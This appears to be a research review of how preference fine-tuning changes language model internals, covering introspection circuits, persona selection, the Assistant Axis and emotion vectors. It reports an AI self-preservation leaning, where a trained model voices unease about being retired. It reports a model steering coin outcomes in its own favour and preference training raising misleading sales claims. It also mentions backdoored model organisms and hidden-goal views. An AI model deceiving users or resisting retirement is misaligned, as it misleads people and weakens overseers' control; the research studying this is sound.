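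The study also measures "belief" from the model's output, not from its internal representations. It shows that the model answers a test question more accurately than it answers a customer. A truth probe applied while the model makes the false claim would be better evidence of what it represents at that moment. The effect was much smaller outside the shopping task. True but misleading statements became 57.8% more frequent in the shopping task, compared with 7.9% on a broader set of assistant tasks and 4.2% or less on political questions.

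### What can be attributed to preference training?

The places where Llama retrieves facts and its direction for simple truths persisted through all of Meta's training, so the preference stage can't have changed them much unless another stage reversed the change. The representations of refusal and sycophantic falsehood did change, but the change can't be attributed to preference training. SFT alone seems to be enough to change the representation of refusal.

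For politics and user opinions, the main change seems to be in how strongly an existing signal affects the answer, and the shopping assistant's behaviour suggests something similar for facts. Only the shopping study compares a model before and after RLHF, and it didn't examine the network's internals. Testing whether preference labels weaken or strengthen the signals' effect on answers would require repeating the steering and patching experiments on an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it.

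## Does preference fine-tuning create new computation?

Preference training can change behaviour greatly by changing how a network uses its existing components. For example, DPO caused GPT-2 to bypass its toxic vectors without removing them. A new circuit would be a deeper change. To show that preference training built one, researchers would have to find a circuit in the trained network that was absent from the checkpoint just before that training, and demonstrate the difference by intervening on both networks.

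### What would count as new

Suppose preference training makes a network more polite to upset users. In the trained network, researchers replace the activations that represent an upset user's mood with those from a calm user, and the share of polite answers falls from 65% to 40%. The same replacement has no visible effect in the checkpoint from before preference training. Training seems to have built a link from the user's mood to politeness.

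But if the earlier network answers politely only 2% of the time, a link could exist there and be hard to detect. The fall from 65% to 40% multiplies the odds of a polite answer by about 0.36. A link of the same strength in the earlier network would lower the share only from 2% to 0.7%, which a small experiment could miss. Researchers can check by adding a constant steering vector that makes the earlier network polite half the time, then repeating the overwrite. If politeness now falls to about 26%, the earlier network already had the link, because a constant vector couldn't have created it.

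### Evidence that fine-tuning reuses old parts

The best-known evidence for reuse comes from other kinds of training. In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small transformers on artificial tasks such as counting letters. They had built or trained the networks, so they knew in advance what each could do. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* reported that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying ability and usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the network used it. When an ability seemed to have disappeared, removing a few neurons or training briefly on a related task brought it back.

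Prakash, Shaham and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects one circuit in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). The circuit performs entity tracking, in which the network reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a group of attention heads finds where the text mentioned the box and retrieves the object. Three fine-tuned versions used much the same circuit, and it followed the same procedure. Versions tuned on arithmetic tracked the objects better than the base model. By patching activations between the models, the researchers traced this improvement to better handling of position.

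Neither study used preference labels, nor did a more recent one from Anthropic's Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned network with the same neuron in its base version. They used model organisms with three kinds of planted problem: backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt; emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

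They judge a neuron's function by what it adds to the residual stream as well as by the text that activates it. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds the name "John" for one prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This matters for claims about reuse, because a neuron that fires on new kinds of text after training may still be adding the same thing.

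However, a circuit consists of connections as well as neurons, so new connections between existing neurons could produce new computation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also gives reason to doubt that narrowly tuned models are good stand-ins for more broadly tuned ones.

*Feature Drift* (2026) comes closer to preference training because it compares base models with chat models, although chat tuning usually includes supervised fine-tuning too. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base models reconstructed base and chat activations about equally well, even though individual features fired differently in the chat models. Some of these features had begun to respond to harmful instructions, and interventions confirmed that they contribute to refusal. *Feature Drift* concludes that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones.

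That conclusion is about concepts and doesn't explain how the chat model comes to use them. If an old feature now responds to harmful requests, something must carry information about harmfulness to it. An autoencoder can show that the feature's direction existed before fine-tuning, but it can't show whether the connections that now activate the feature also existed then.

### Noticing an inserted concept

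The strongest evidence for new computation comes from a task in which a model must detect that researchers have altered its activations. Lindsey (2026) introduced the task in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a steering vector for a concept, added it to a model's residual stream, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time.

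Detecting the injection is harder to explain than naming the concept. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a network could name the concept without detecting anything unusual, but bread has no obvious connection with the answer "yes". Lindsey also required the model to report the injection before its own writing could reveal the concept. The study didn't identify the mechanism, which Lindsey thinks could be shallow and narrowly specialised.

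*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for that mechanism, mainly in the Instruct version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. For each of 500 words, the researchers ran the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, took the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They added four times this vector at layer 37 while the model answered. The prompt explained that half of the trials would contain an injected thought. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each answer claimed to detect one. The main measure is

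$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{detect}\mid\text{injection}) - P(\text{detect}\mid\text{no injection}),$$

in percentage points. A model that claims to detect something in 40% of trials whether or not there is anything to detect scores zero.

Gemma detected 38.2% of the injections and raised no false alarms. Its detection rate was at least 90% for 55 of the words, including garlic at 100%, and zero for 63, including silk. The absence of false alarms holds for prompts that number the trial from 1 to 10, but some other numbers made the model report thoughts that weren't there. With "Trial 30" in the prompt, it consistently and falsely reported apples.

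### The circuit in Gemma

The researchers traced the mechanism with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a small number of active features. They found two groups of features that mattered.

"Gate" features promote the answer "No". The most important one, in layer 45, responds in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". On the detection question, it is most active without an injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it.

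A single feature can't easily produce this pattern by reading the injected vector directly. If adding the vector lowered the feature's match with the residual stream, subtracting it would raise the match. At least two earlier features have to do part of the work, as in this simplified gate, where $s$ is the strength of the injection:

$$g = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \max(0,\,0.2s) - \max(0,\,-0.2s)\big).$$

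With no injection, the gate's activity is 1. At an injection strength of 4, the first inner term lowers it to 0.2, and at −4 the second does the same. The gate therefore responds to the size of the injection, not its direction.

The earlier features, called evidence carriers, number in the hundreds of thousands and are concentrated in the layers just after the injection. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to interjections or informal transitions. Each responds to a disturbance along its own direction, and together they reduce the gates' activation.

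Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset fewer than 200 gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate activations from injected runs into ordinary ones, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time, although none had been injected. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. But the carriers matter only in large numbers, since the researchers had to reset about 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

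The same experiments count against the simplest alternative, that some concept vectors happen to push the model towards "yes". If they did, the opposite vectors would push it away from "yes". The researchers took pairs of words that the model often detected and injected the difference between the two vectors, then the opposite of that difference. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of words that the model seldom detected. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no measurable difference.

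It remains possible that any large disturbance simply makes the model less likely to answer with a firm "No". According to the paper's review of earlier work, Godet found that injections in Mistral-22B made "yes" more likely by a similar amount for unrelated questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" But the size of the disturbance can't be the whole explanation in Gemma, because longer vectors were slightly less likely to trigger detection. Godet also found above-chance detection in a task without a yes-or-no answer. Asking Gemma various questions whose answer is obviously "no" during the same injections would show how specific its response is.

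### Does the base model lack the circuit?

The Gemma base model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. At 42%, the rate had plenty of room to rise or fall, so a near-certain answer can't have hidden a link here as it did in the politeness example. In the Instruct model, the injections would have multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 60 even if the true rate of false alarms were 1%. An injected concept therefore has a large effect on the Instruct model's answer and almost none on the base model's.

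The crude explanation also fits this contrast, because the base model had no firm tendency to answer "No" that could be weakened, so the internal measurements are important. The main gates responded to injections much more weakly in the base model, or not at all. Patching also found no layer that mattered for detection in the base model, whereas layer 45 stood out in the Instruct model. This adds little, because the base model had no difference in behaviour for patching to restore.

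The gate measurements are better evidence, but they use a transcoder trained on the Instruct model for both networks. Like a frozen probe, it could miss equivalent gates in the base model if they lie along different directions. A transcoder trained on the base model would help show whether such gates exist there.

Even if the circuit is new, its parts may predate fine-tuning. Any network that has learned English needs features for text that leads up to "no", and the carriers for geology or astronomy also look like products of pretraining. The arrangement that lets so many unrelated features switch off the same default answer does seem to be new. Of the four outcomes in the first section, this is closest to old parts reconnected so extensively that they form a new circuit. The researchers say they did not identify how training produces the change.

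This comes close to showing that Gemma's post-training as a whole created a new computation, but it doesn't show which stage was responsible.

### Base, SFT and DPO checkpoints

To compare training stages, the researchers injected 50 concepts at layer 25 in the released checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B. Both the base and SFT checkpoints often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected. Discrimination was −11.5 points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO. The negative score means that the SFT model reported a thought more often without an injection than with one. The judging rules may explain part of this, because they counted incoherent answers as failures to detect, and strong injections can make answers incoherent.

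The researchers then trained the SFT checkpoint themselves, using LoRA updates and 5,000 machine-labelled preference pairs drawn at random from Dolci. One pass through the data took only about 625 steps. The table gives discrimination after each kind of training, so the gain from DPO is the rise from −11.5 to +14.4, about 26 points. The last column gives the share of injections that the model both detected and named.

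| Training from the SFT checkpoint | Discrimination (points) | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the reference network | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| A different contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO with a random half of the labels swapped | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with all labels swapped | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
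| SFT on the chosen answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |

The comparison between chosen and rejected answers seems essential. SFT on the same chosen answers didn't help, and adding a KL penalty made no difference, so neither good examples nor staying close to the starting network can explain the result. The exact form of the DPO loss doesn't matter much, since a different contrastive loss worked equally well. DPO applied directly to the base model, without SFT, gave +8.4.

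The most revealing control swaps half of the labels at random, which leaves no consistent preference in the pairs. Discrimination then ends up near zero, so the network needs to learn which answers are better in order to discriminate. But training on the random labels still raised the score by 12 points from its starting level, almost half of the full gain. This part of the gain may have little to do with detecting injections, because a network that simply stopped reporting detections would also score about zero.

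The subject of the pairs matters less. The researchers divided the data into eight areas, including maths, code and safety. Training on all but one area still gave between +8.3 and +14.2 points, depending on which area was left out. Training on a single area gave between +3.8 points (safety) and +14.9 points (multilingual text). The network therefore probably did not learn to detect injections from a few conversations about the inner life of AI systems.

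The effect is sensitive to the training settings. DPO gave the +14.4 points in the table with $\beta$ at 0.1, but only +5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3, or no discrimination, at 0.5. The result at 0.5 is consistent with $\beta$'s role as the penalty for moving away from the reference network, but that role doesn't explain why 0.01 gave a smaller effect than 0.1.

The attempt to reproduce the effect in Gemma was less successful. The base model scored −2.7. The best of three DPO runs, with $\beta = 0.005$, scored +4.6, and the run with $\beta = 0.1$ scored −4.9. Google's Instruct model scores +38.2, so the best run closed less than a fifth of the gap between the base and Instruct models. The researchers suspect that Google's recipe includes stages or data that they couldn't reproduce.

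The circuit comes from Google's Instruct model, but the evidence that DPO matters comes mostly from OLMo's answers. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to look for gates and carriers in OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints and repeat the interventions in both.

### Could DPO have revealed an ability that was already there?

The training data suggest that OLMo probably had most of the computation it needed to detect a disturbance in its activations before preference fine-tuning. No preference pair rewarded it for detecting one, and 625 small training steps on ordinary requests seem too few to build a circuit for a task that never came up.

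Several experiments do find abilities that models have but don't normally show. Chat training often teaches models to deny having thoughts, which could also make them deny an injected thought. At half the usual injection strength, removing the refusal direction from Gemma Instruct raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Similarly, Lindsey found that Claude versions trained to avoid refusals detected injected thoughts better than some older public models built on the same pretrained network.

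The researchers also trained a single constant vector to improve detection in Gemma Instruct, using examples with 400 concepts, and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, still without false alarms. A vector of 5,376 numbers can't contain a circuit, so the network must already have contained most of the circuitry for detection.

But both interventions started from the finished Instruct model. They show that it can detect more than it normally reports, but not that it could do so before preference training. A more useful experiment would be to train the same kind of vector on OLMo's SFT checkpoint. If detection of new concepts rose to the level of the DPO checkpoint, DPO probably revealed an existing circuit. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that DPO created a new one, since the ability might require more than adding one constant vector.

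SFT's failure in the table also doesn't settle the question. In another set of experiments, the researchers further trained five finished chat models on about 1,000 pairs in which the chosen answer affirmed having internal states and the rejected one denied it. DPO raised detection in most of the models and kept false alarms near zero. SFT on the same data didn't do this and often led to indiscriminate claims. Since Gemma Instruct could already detect injections, SFT can evidently fail to bring out an ability that a network already has.

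A shift in the default answer could also account for some of OLMo's improvement. Suppose an injection adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes" both before and after DPO. If the network answers "yes" 98% of the time without an injection, the injection raises that to 99.7%, so discrimination is under 2 points. If DPO lowers the default to 5%, the same injection raises it to 28%, and discrimination is 23 points. Discrimination improves even though the injection's effect on the log-odds hasn't changed. Comparing the log-odds at the SFT and DPO checkpoints would test this explanation. It doesn't work for the Gemma base model, where the default was near 42%.

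The Gemma comparison is hard to explain unless some computation changed between the base and Instruct versions. The OLMo experiments show that preference pairs can produce the behaviour, but the results fit about equally well whether training built a new ability or released an existing one.

The ability is also narrower than the word "introspection" suggests. The trained vector improved detection but made Gemma worse at recognising replies that researchers had written into the conversation in its place, with the rate falling from 36.3% to 16.1%. Detection was most reliable when the model answered as its usual assistant, so part of the change may be in which persona the model adopts.

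### Learning when to use old steps

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* describes a third possibility, in which training mainly teaches a network when to use steps it can already perform. The paper examines models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It concerns training for reasoning, not training on preference labels, but its method suits the question of whether training creates new computation.

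One study tries to reproduce the difference between a base model and its reasoning version with simple components. It uses sparse autoencoders to sort reasoning steps into types, then finds a steering vector for each type that makes the base model perform that kind of step. A separate classifier determines when to apply each vector. If this hybrid solves problems nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been able to carry out the steps.

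They built hybrids for nine reasoning models. The hybrids recovered much more of the performance for the five models trained with reinforcement learning than for the four trained by distillation, a form of SFT in which a network imitates a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a network when to use existing mechanisms, while distillation changes the mechanisms. But the hybrids could also have recovered less for the distilled models because steering vectors describe those models' reasoning steps poorly.

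This result and the OLMo result can both be true, although they seem opposed because in OLMo, imitation failed to produce detection of injected concepts and DPO succeeded. The hybrids are judged by how many problems they solve, so they would not reveal a side effect like this detection. Imitation can also change a network a great deal without producing one particular ability.

Selecting when to use a step also requires computation. In the hybrid, the classifier outside the base model does this. The reasoning model has to do it internally, so if the base model has no circuit for this, reinforcement learning must have built one. Using old steps with new timing can therefore still involve a new circuit, though perhaps a much smaller one than the improvement in performance would suggest.

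Researchers could apply the same method to preference training. They would start from an SFT checkpoint, add steering vectors for behaviours such as refusing or apologising, and train a classifier to decide when to apply each one. They could then remove the classifier and test whether a signal already present in the SFT network predicts those moments as well as the classifier did. If it does, DPO may only have needed to connect that signal to the behaviour.

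## Does it select a character the network could already play?

If training mostly teaches a network when to use abilities it already has, it might do so by selecting which character the network plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it, and that later training makes one character, the Assistant, more probable and refines its traits. They don't claim the idea as their own, and they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains.

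### Training examples as evidence about a character

In the formal version of this idea, the base model has a probability distribution over the characters who might be answering, and each training example is evidence about which character it is. Characters likely to give the answer in the example gain probability, and the others lose it. The network then predicts what the more probable characters would do in situations the training never covered.

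If fine-tuning selects a character the network could already play, that would explain some strange results. A network that learned to use archaic bird names also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Training on insecure code can make a network malicious in general, but much less so if the prompts ask for insecure code. On this account, the effect is weaker because writing bad code on request doesn't suggest that the writer is malicious.

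Preference labels fit the theory less neatly than example answers do. Suppose that the network before training is a mixture of characters $c$ with probabilities $p(c)$, each with its own distribution of answers $\pi_c$. The tilt formula from the first section then gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_c p(c)\,\pi_c(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reward makes some characters more probable, but it also changes how each one answers. Suppose a courteous character is polite 90% of the time and a brusque one 10%, and the network plays the courteous one 12.5% of the time. Then 20% of answers are polite, as in the first section's example, and the same reward raises that to 65%. But the courteous character's share rises only to 37%. The rest of the increase comes from the brusque character, who is now polite 45% of the time.

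If training could change only the characters' shares, the courteous character would need a share of 69% to produce the same 65%. Pure selection and the tilt would differ in how often the character's other habits appear. If the courteous character often recommends a second opinion and the brusque one never does, pure selection would make such recommendations much more common than the tilt would.

The objective therefore doesn't require the network to select a character. The persona selection model is a claim about how networks generalise, and its main argument is that reusing a character is a simple way to fit the training data. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which adapts existing limbs instead of growing new ones.

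### Neither a filter nor a new agent

If preference training selects a character the network could already play, the network should represent the Assistant with the same features it uses for fictional and real people, and several related traits should change together. If training built a new agent, the Assistant's behaviour would depend on representations that have little to do with the people in the pretraining text. If training only added a filter, the network would represent the same speaker as before, and a later component would block some of the output.

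Some evidence fits this prediction. Marks and colleagues cite a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour and strongly controlled the broader misbehaviour that resulted. The feature also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. They warn that researchers may mostly find reused features because these may be easier to interpret than new ones.

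The theory allows for other changes. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so training has to teach it. Marks and colleagues also describe a range of views about where a chatbot's goals come from. In the "operating system" view, the network only simulates the character, and all the goals are the character's, though training may add something simple like a content filter. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and only plays the character. In an intermediate view, a "router" switches between characters to pursue a goal none of them has, such as keeping the user engaged.

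### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conducted the most direct search for the Assistant among other characters. They had three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. They averaged the residual stream over each role's answers and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

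The strongest direction was much the same in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with roles like evaluator and analyst at one end and bard and ghost at the other. When the models were given no role, their activations lay very close to the evaluator and analyst end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in this default state minus the average activation across the roles.

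Moving along the axis changes who the model claims to be. Told to act as a debugger, Qwen still gave its own name, but after steering away from the Assistant end it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. The researchers also tried keeping activations from falling too far along the axis. If $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed, they replaced $h$ with

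$$h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

With $\tau = 5$, an activation of 2 rises to 5, and an activation of 7 does not change. In Qwen and Llama, this adjustment reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful role, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

The other characters therefore remain available after training, much as the toxic vectors did after DPO. Ordinary conversation can bring them out too. Models stayed near the Assistant end in coding and writing sessions but drifted away from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message.

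### Does the axis exist in the base model?

Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chat model's answers through its base model and found nearly the same main directions in the activations of both models. This shows that the base model represents a bard's words differently from an analyst's. Any network that predicts text well should be able to do that, so the result doesn't show that the base model uses these directions to select a character when it generates text.

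Steering gives better evidence. Lu and colleagues added the axis from the chat models to the activations of the Gemma and Llama base models, then had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned more traits such as friendliness. The axis therefore had a related effect before any chat training, but it seemed to represent helpful humans, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it became associated with being an AI later.

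This supports the view that training partly selects an existing character and partly constructs a new one. Training may have started with a helpful professional and added the knowledge that this professional is an AI, which could require new connections. The study can't show whether such connections formed, because it examined directions in the activations, not the circuits that place the model along them. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a single direction probably misses part of the Assistant, and that some of it may be in the weights without showing up in the activations.

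### Emotion concepts before and after training

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured how Anthropic's training changed the character's moods in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations on its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions that varied in neutral text.

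These vectors influence what Claude does. Researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Adding the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so they aren't specific to the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything.

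They gave the base and final models neutral questions and emotionally difficult ones, and measured how active the emotion vectors were just before the answer began. *Brooding*, *reflective*, *vulnerable*, *gloomy* and *sad* were among the emotions that were more active in the final model, while *playful*, *exuberant*, *spiteful*, *enthusiastic* and *obstinate* were less active. The overall pattern was still similar, with a correlation between the two models of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on difficult ones.

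The answers changed in the same direction. When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base model answered that it would accept the decision and had no strong wish to preserve itself. The final model answered that there might be "something unsettling about obsolescence".

These changes are consistent with the selection of a more thoughtful character, but they don't amount to ten separate pieces of evidence. Emotion vectors are related, mostly through how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, so a shift towards less pleasant and less intense emotions would move all ten. The changes on neutral and difficult questions also had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that training added much the same shift regardless of the question. That resembles the nearly constant vector that Raina and colleagues found after DPO, and a constant vector could come from a change of character or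 only a change of tone.

Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors for both models and assumed that they kept their meaning. An independent study, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), supports the assumption that such vectors exist before chat training. It repeated the method on the Gemma 2 27B base model, where the main direction had a correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant emotions are, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Much of the structure was already present in the vectors for single words, before the first layer, so finding it in a base model isn't strong evidence that the model simulates characters. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two other open models, but the direction was clear at different layers. The study doesn't attribute these differences to any stage of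 training.

Asked the question about retirement, the base model already described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had made to be helpful, harmless and honest. It presumably learned this from text by or about earlier chatbots. Marks and colleagues expect such text to influence new models, so part of the character that training "selects" may come from earlier models' preference training.

### Which stage selects the character?

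Neither the Assistant Axis study nor the emotion study separates the effects of SFT from those of preference training. The best evidence on what each stage does comes from *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data and compared them with the released models, which had also had reinforcement learning and other training.

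The tests covered a wide range of traits:

- how often a model made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, and how often it recognised that it was in a test
- how often it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones
- how often it cheated when it had to speed up a program
- how often various unwanted behaviours appeared in its answers to 50,000 real user prompts

The SFT-only and released models scored very similarly across the tests. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related traits. If a selected character explains those traits, preference feedback did little to select it in this case.

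The result surprised the team, which warns against applying it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. One commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. Results from open models support the team's caution. DPO on Dolci made the Llama network give more harmful responses, and in OLMo, DPO produced a detection ability that SFT did not.

The experiment didn't test the models after pretraining alone, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT. Other readers asked whether "SFT" included imitation of another model's answers. If it did, and that model had already had preference training, human preferences could have reached Gemini through imitation. Similar scores also don't show that the two versions work alike internally.

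The team's sequel, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (14 June 2026), reports that simple filters failed, even though removing the examples that display a trait should help if SFT causes it. Persona selection is one of the team's seven hypotheses, according to a published summary, *Google DeepMind Explores Why SFT Filters Fail for LLM Safety*. The remaining examples may suggest the same kind of character, who would still display the trait. But the other hypotheses include ordinary generalisation and subliminal learning. Bhalla and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to filter invented links out of DPO data.

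### A theory that can explain too much

One objection to the theory is that almost any change in behaviour fits some character. A commenter on the online forum version of *the persona selection model* applied this to insecure code. Most people who write such code are careless or untrained, and very few are malicious, so if training on it had left the network harmless, the theory could have explained that too.

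One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberately bad, and that the theory predicts only a rise in malice compared with the original network. This doesn't settle the matter, because the prediction depends on how many malicious characters there were, how strongly the code points to them and how much each example counts, and nobody measured these beforehand. Suppose that 0.1% of the characters a network might play are malicious, and that they are 50 times as likely as the others to write a given piece of bad code. One example then raises their share to about 5%, two independent examples raise it to 71%, and a few more bring it close to 100%. The commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which would be far more convincing.

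In a similar case, preference training with DPO on Dolci made a network praise nonsensical physics. If this had selected a more flattering character, the network should have flattered people on other subjects too. The theory can accommodate this result because Marks and colleagues allow the character to vary with the context, but it predicts less the more freely the character varies.

### Preferences outside the Assistant's turn

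Marks and colleagues report one result that limits the simplest version of their theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that the model would get a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if tails. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue it in the *user's* voice. In one example, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

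A network that merely predicts a conversation between a user and a selected Assistant has no basis for predicting that the coin will land in the Assistant's favor. The network may have goals of its own, or it may have learned to write stories that turn out well for the Assistant. The Assistant's traits may also have spread to everything the network writes. The experiment shows that training changed more than what the Assistant says, but it can't distinguish between these explanations, and it tests Anthropic's whole training process rather than preference feedback alone.

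### Long reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no characters to select from. Networks that started from random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on human games. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that training language models for much longer could create behaviour that no pretrained character had. The evidence they cite is mixed. Language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

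The Assistant might also change gradually. A commenter on *the persona selection model* expects training on long tasks to distort the original character until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text. Early in that process, the Assistant would still look like a selected character, and its representations might lie close to those of the original character.

This objection is weaker for preference fine-tuning alone, because a stage like DPO is short, discourages large departures from the starting network, and compares answers that a helpful person could have written. The objection matters more for finished models, since preference training is only one part of the long process that produces them. Marks and colleagues say that the theory hadn't become noticeably less useful during 2025, when companies substantially expanded later training, but they find it plausible that the theory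 will become less useful.

### What would count against selection?

Marks and colleagues would count behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character as evidence against the theory, unless the network was simply bad at playing its part. For example, they attribute miscounting the letters in "strawberry" to limited ability. This exception makes the theory hard to disprove, because observers can describe many kinds of alien behaviour as poor acting.

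Researchers could test this more strictly by making predictions before training. They could measure which traits go together across the characters that an SFT checkpoint can play, then predict the side effects of preference pairs that reward only one of those traits. They would then run DPO on those pairs, and a control with half the labels swapped. If the rewarded trait changed but the related ones didn't, or if unrelated traits changed just as much, selection would be a poor description of what preference training does.

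Even a successful prediction would not identify the mechanism. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training then teaches it to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The answers would be the same, but the network would represent a speaker who is hiding something only if it played Alice. Switching to Bob would also require a mechanism that recognises the topic and changes the character. That mechanism might have existed before training or be a new circuit. Researchers could test for the lie with a probe trained on dishonest characters and for the switch by patching activations between questions about the Olympics and questions about other events.
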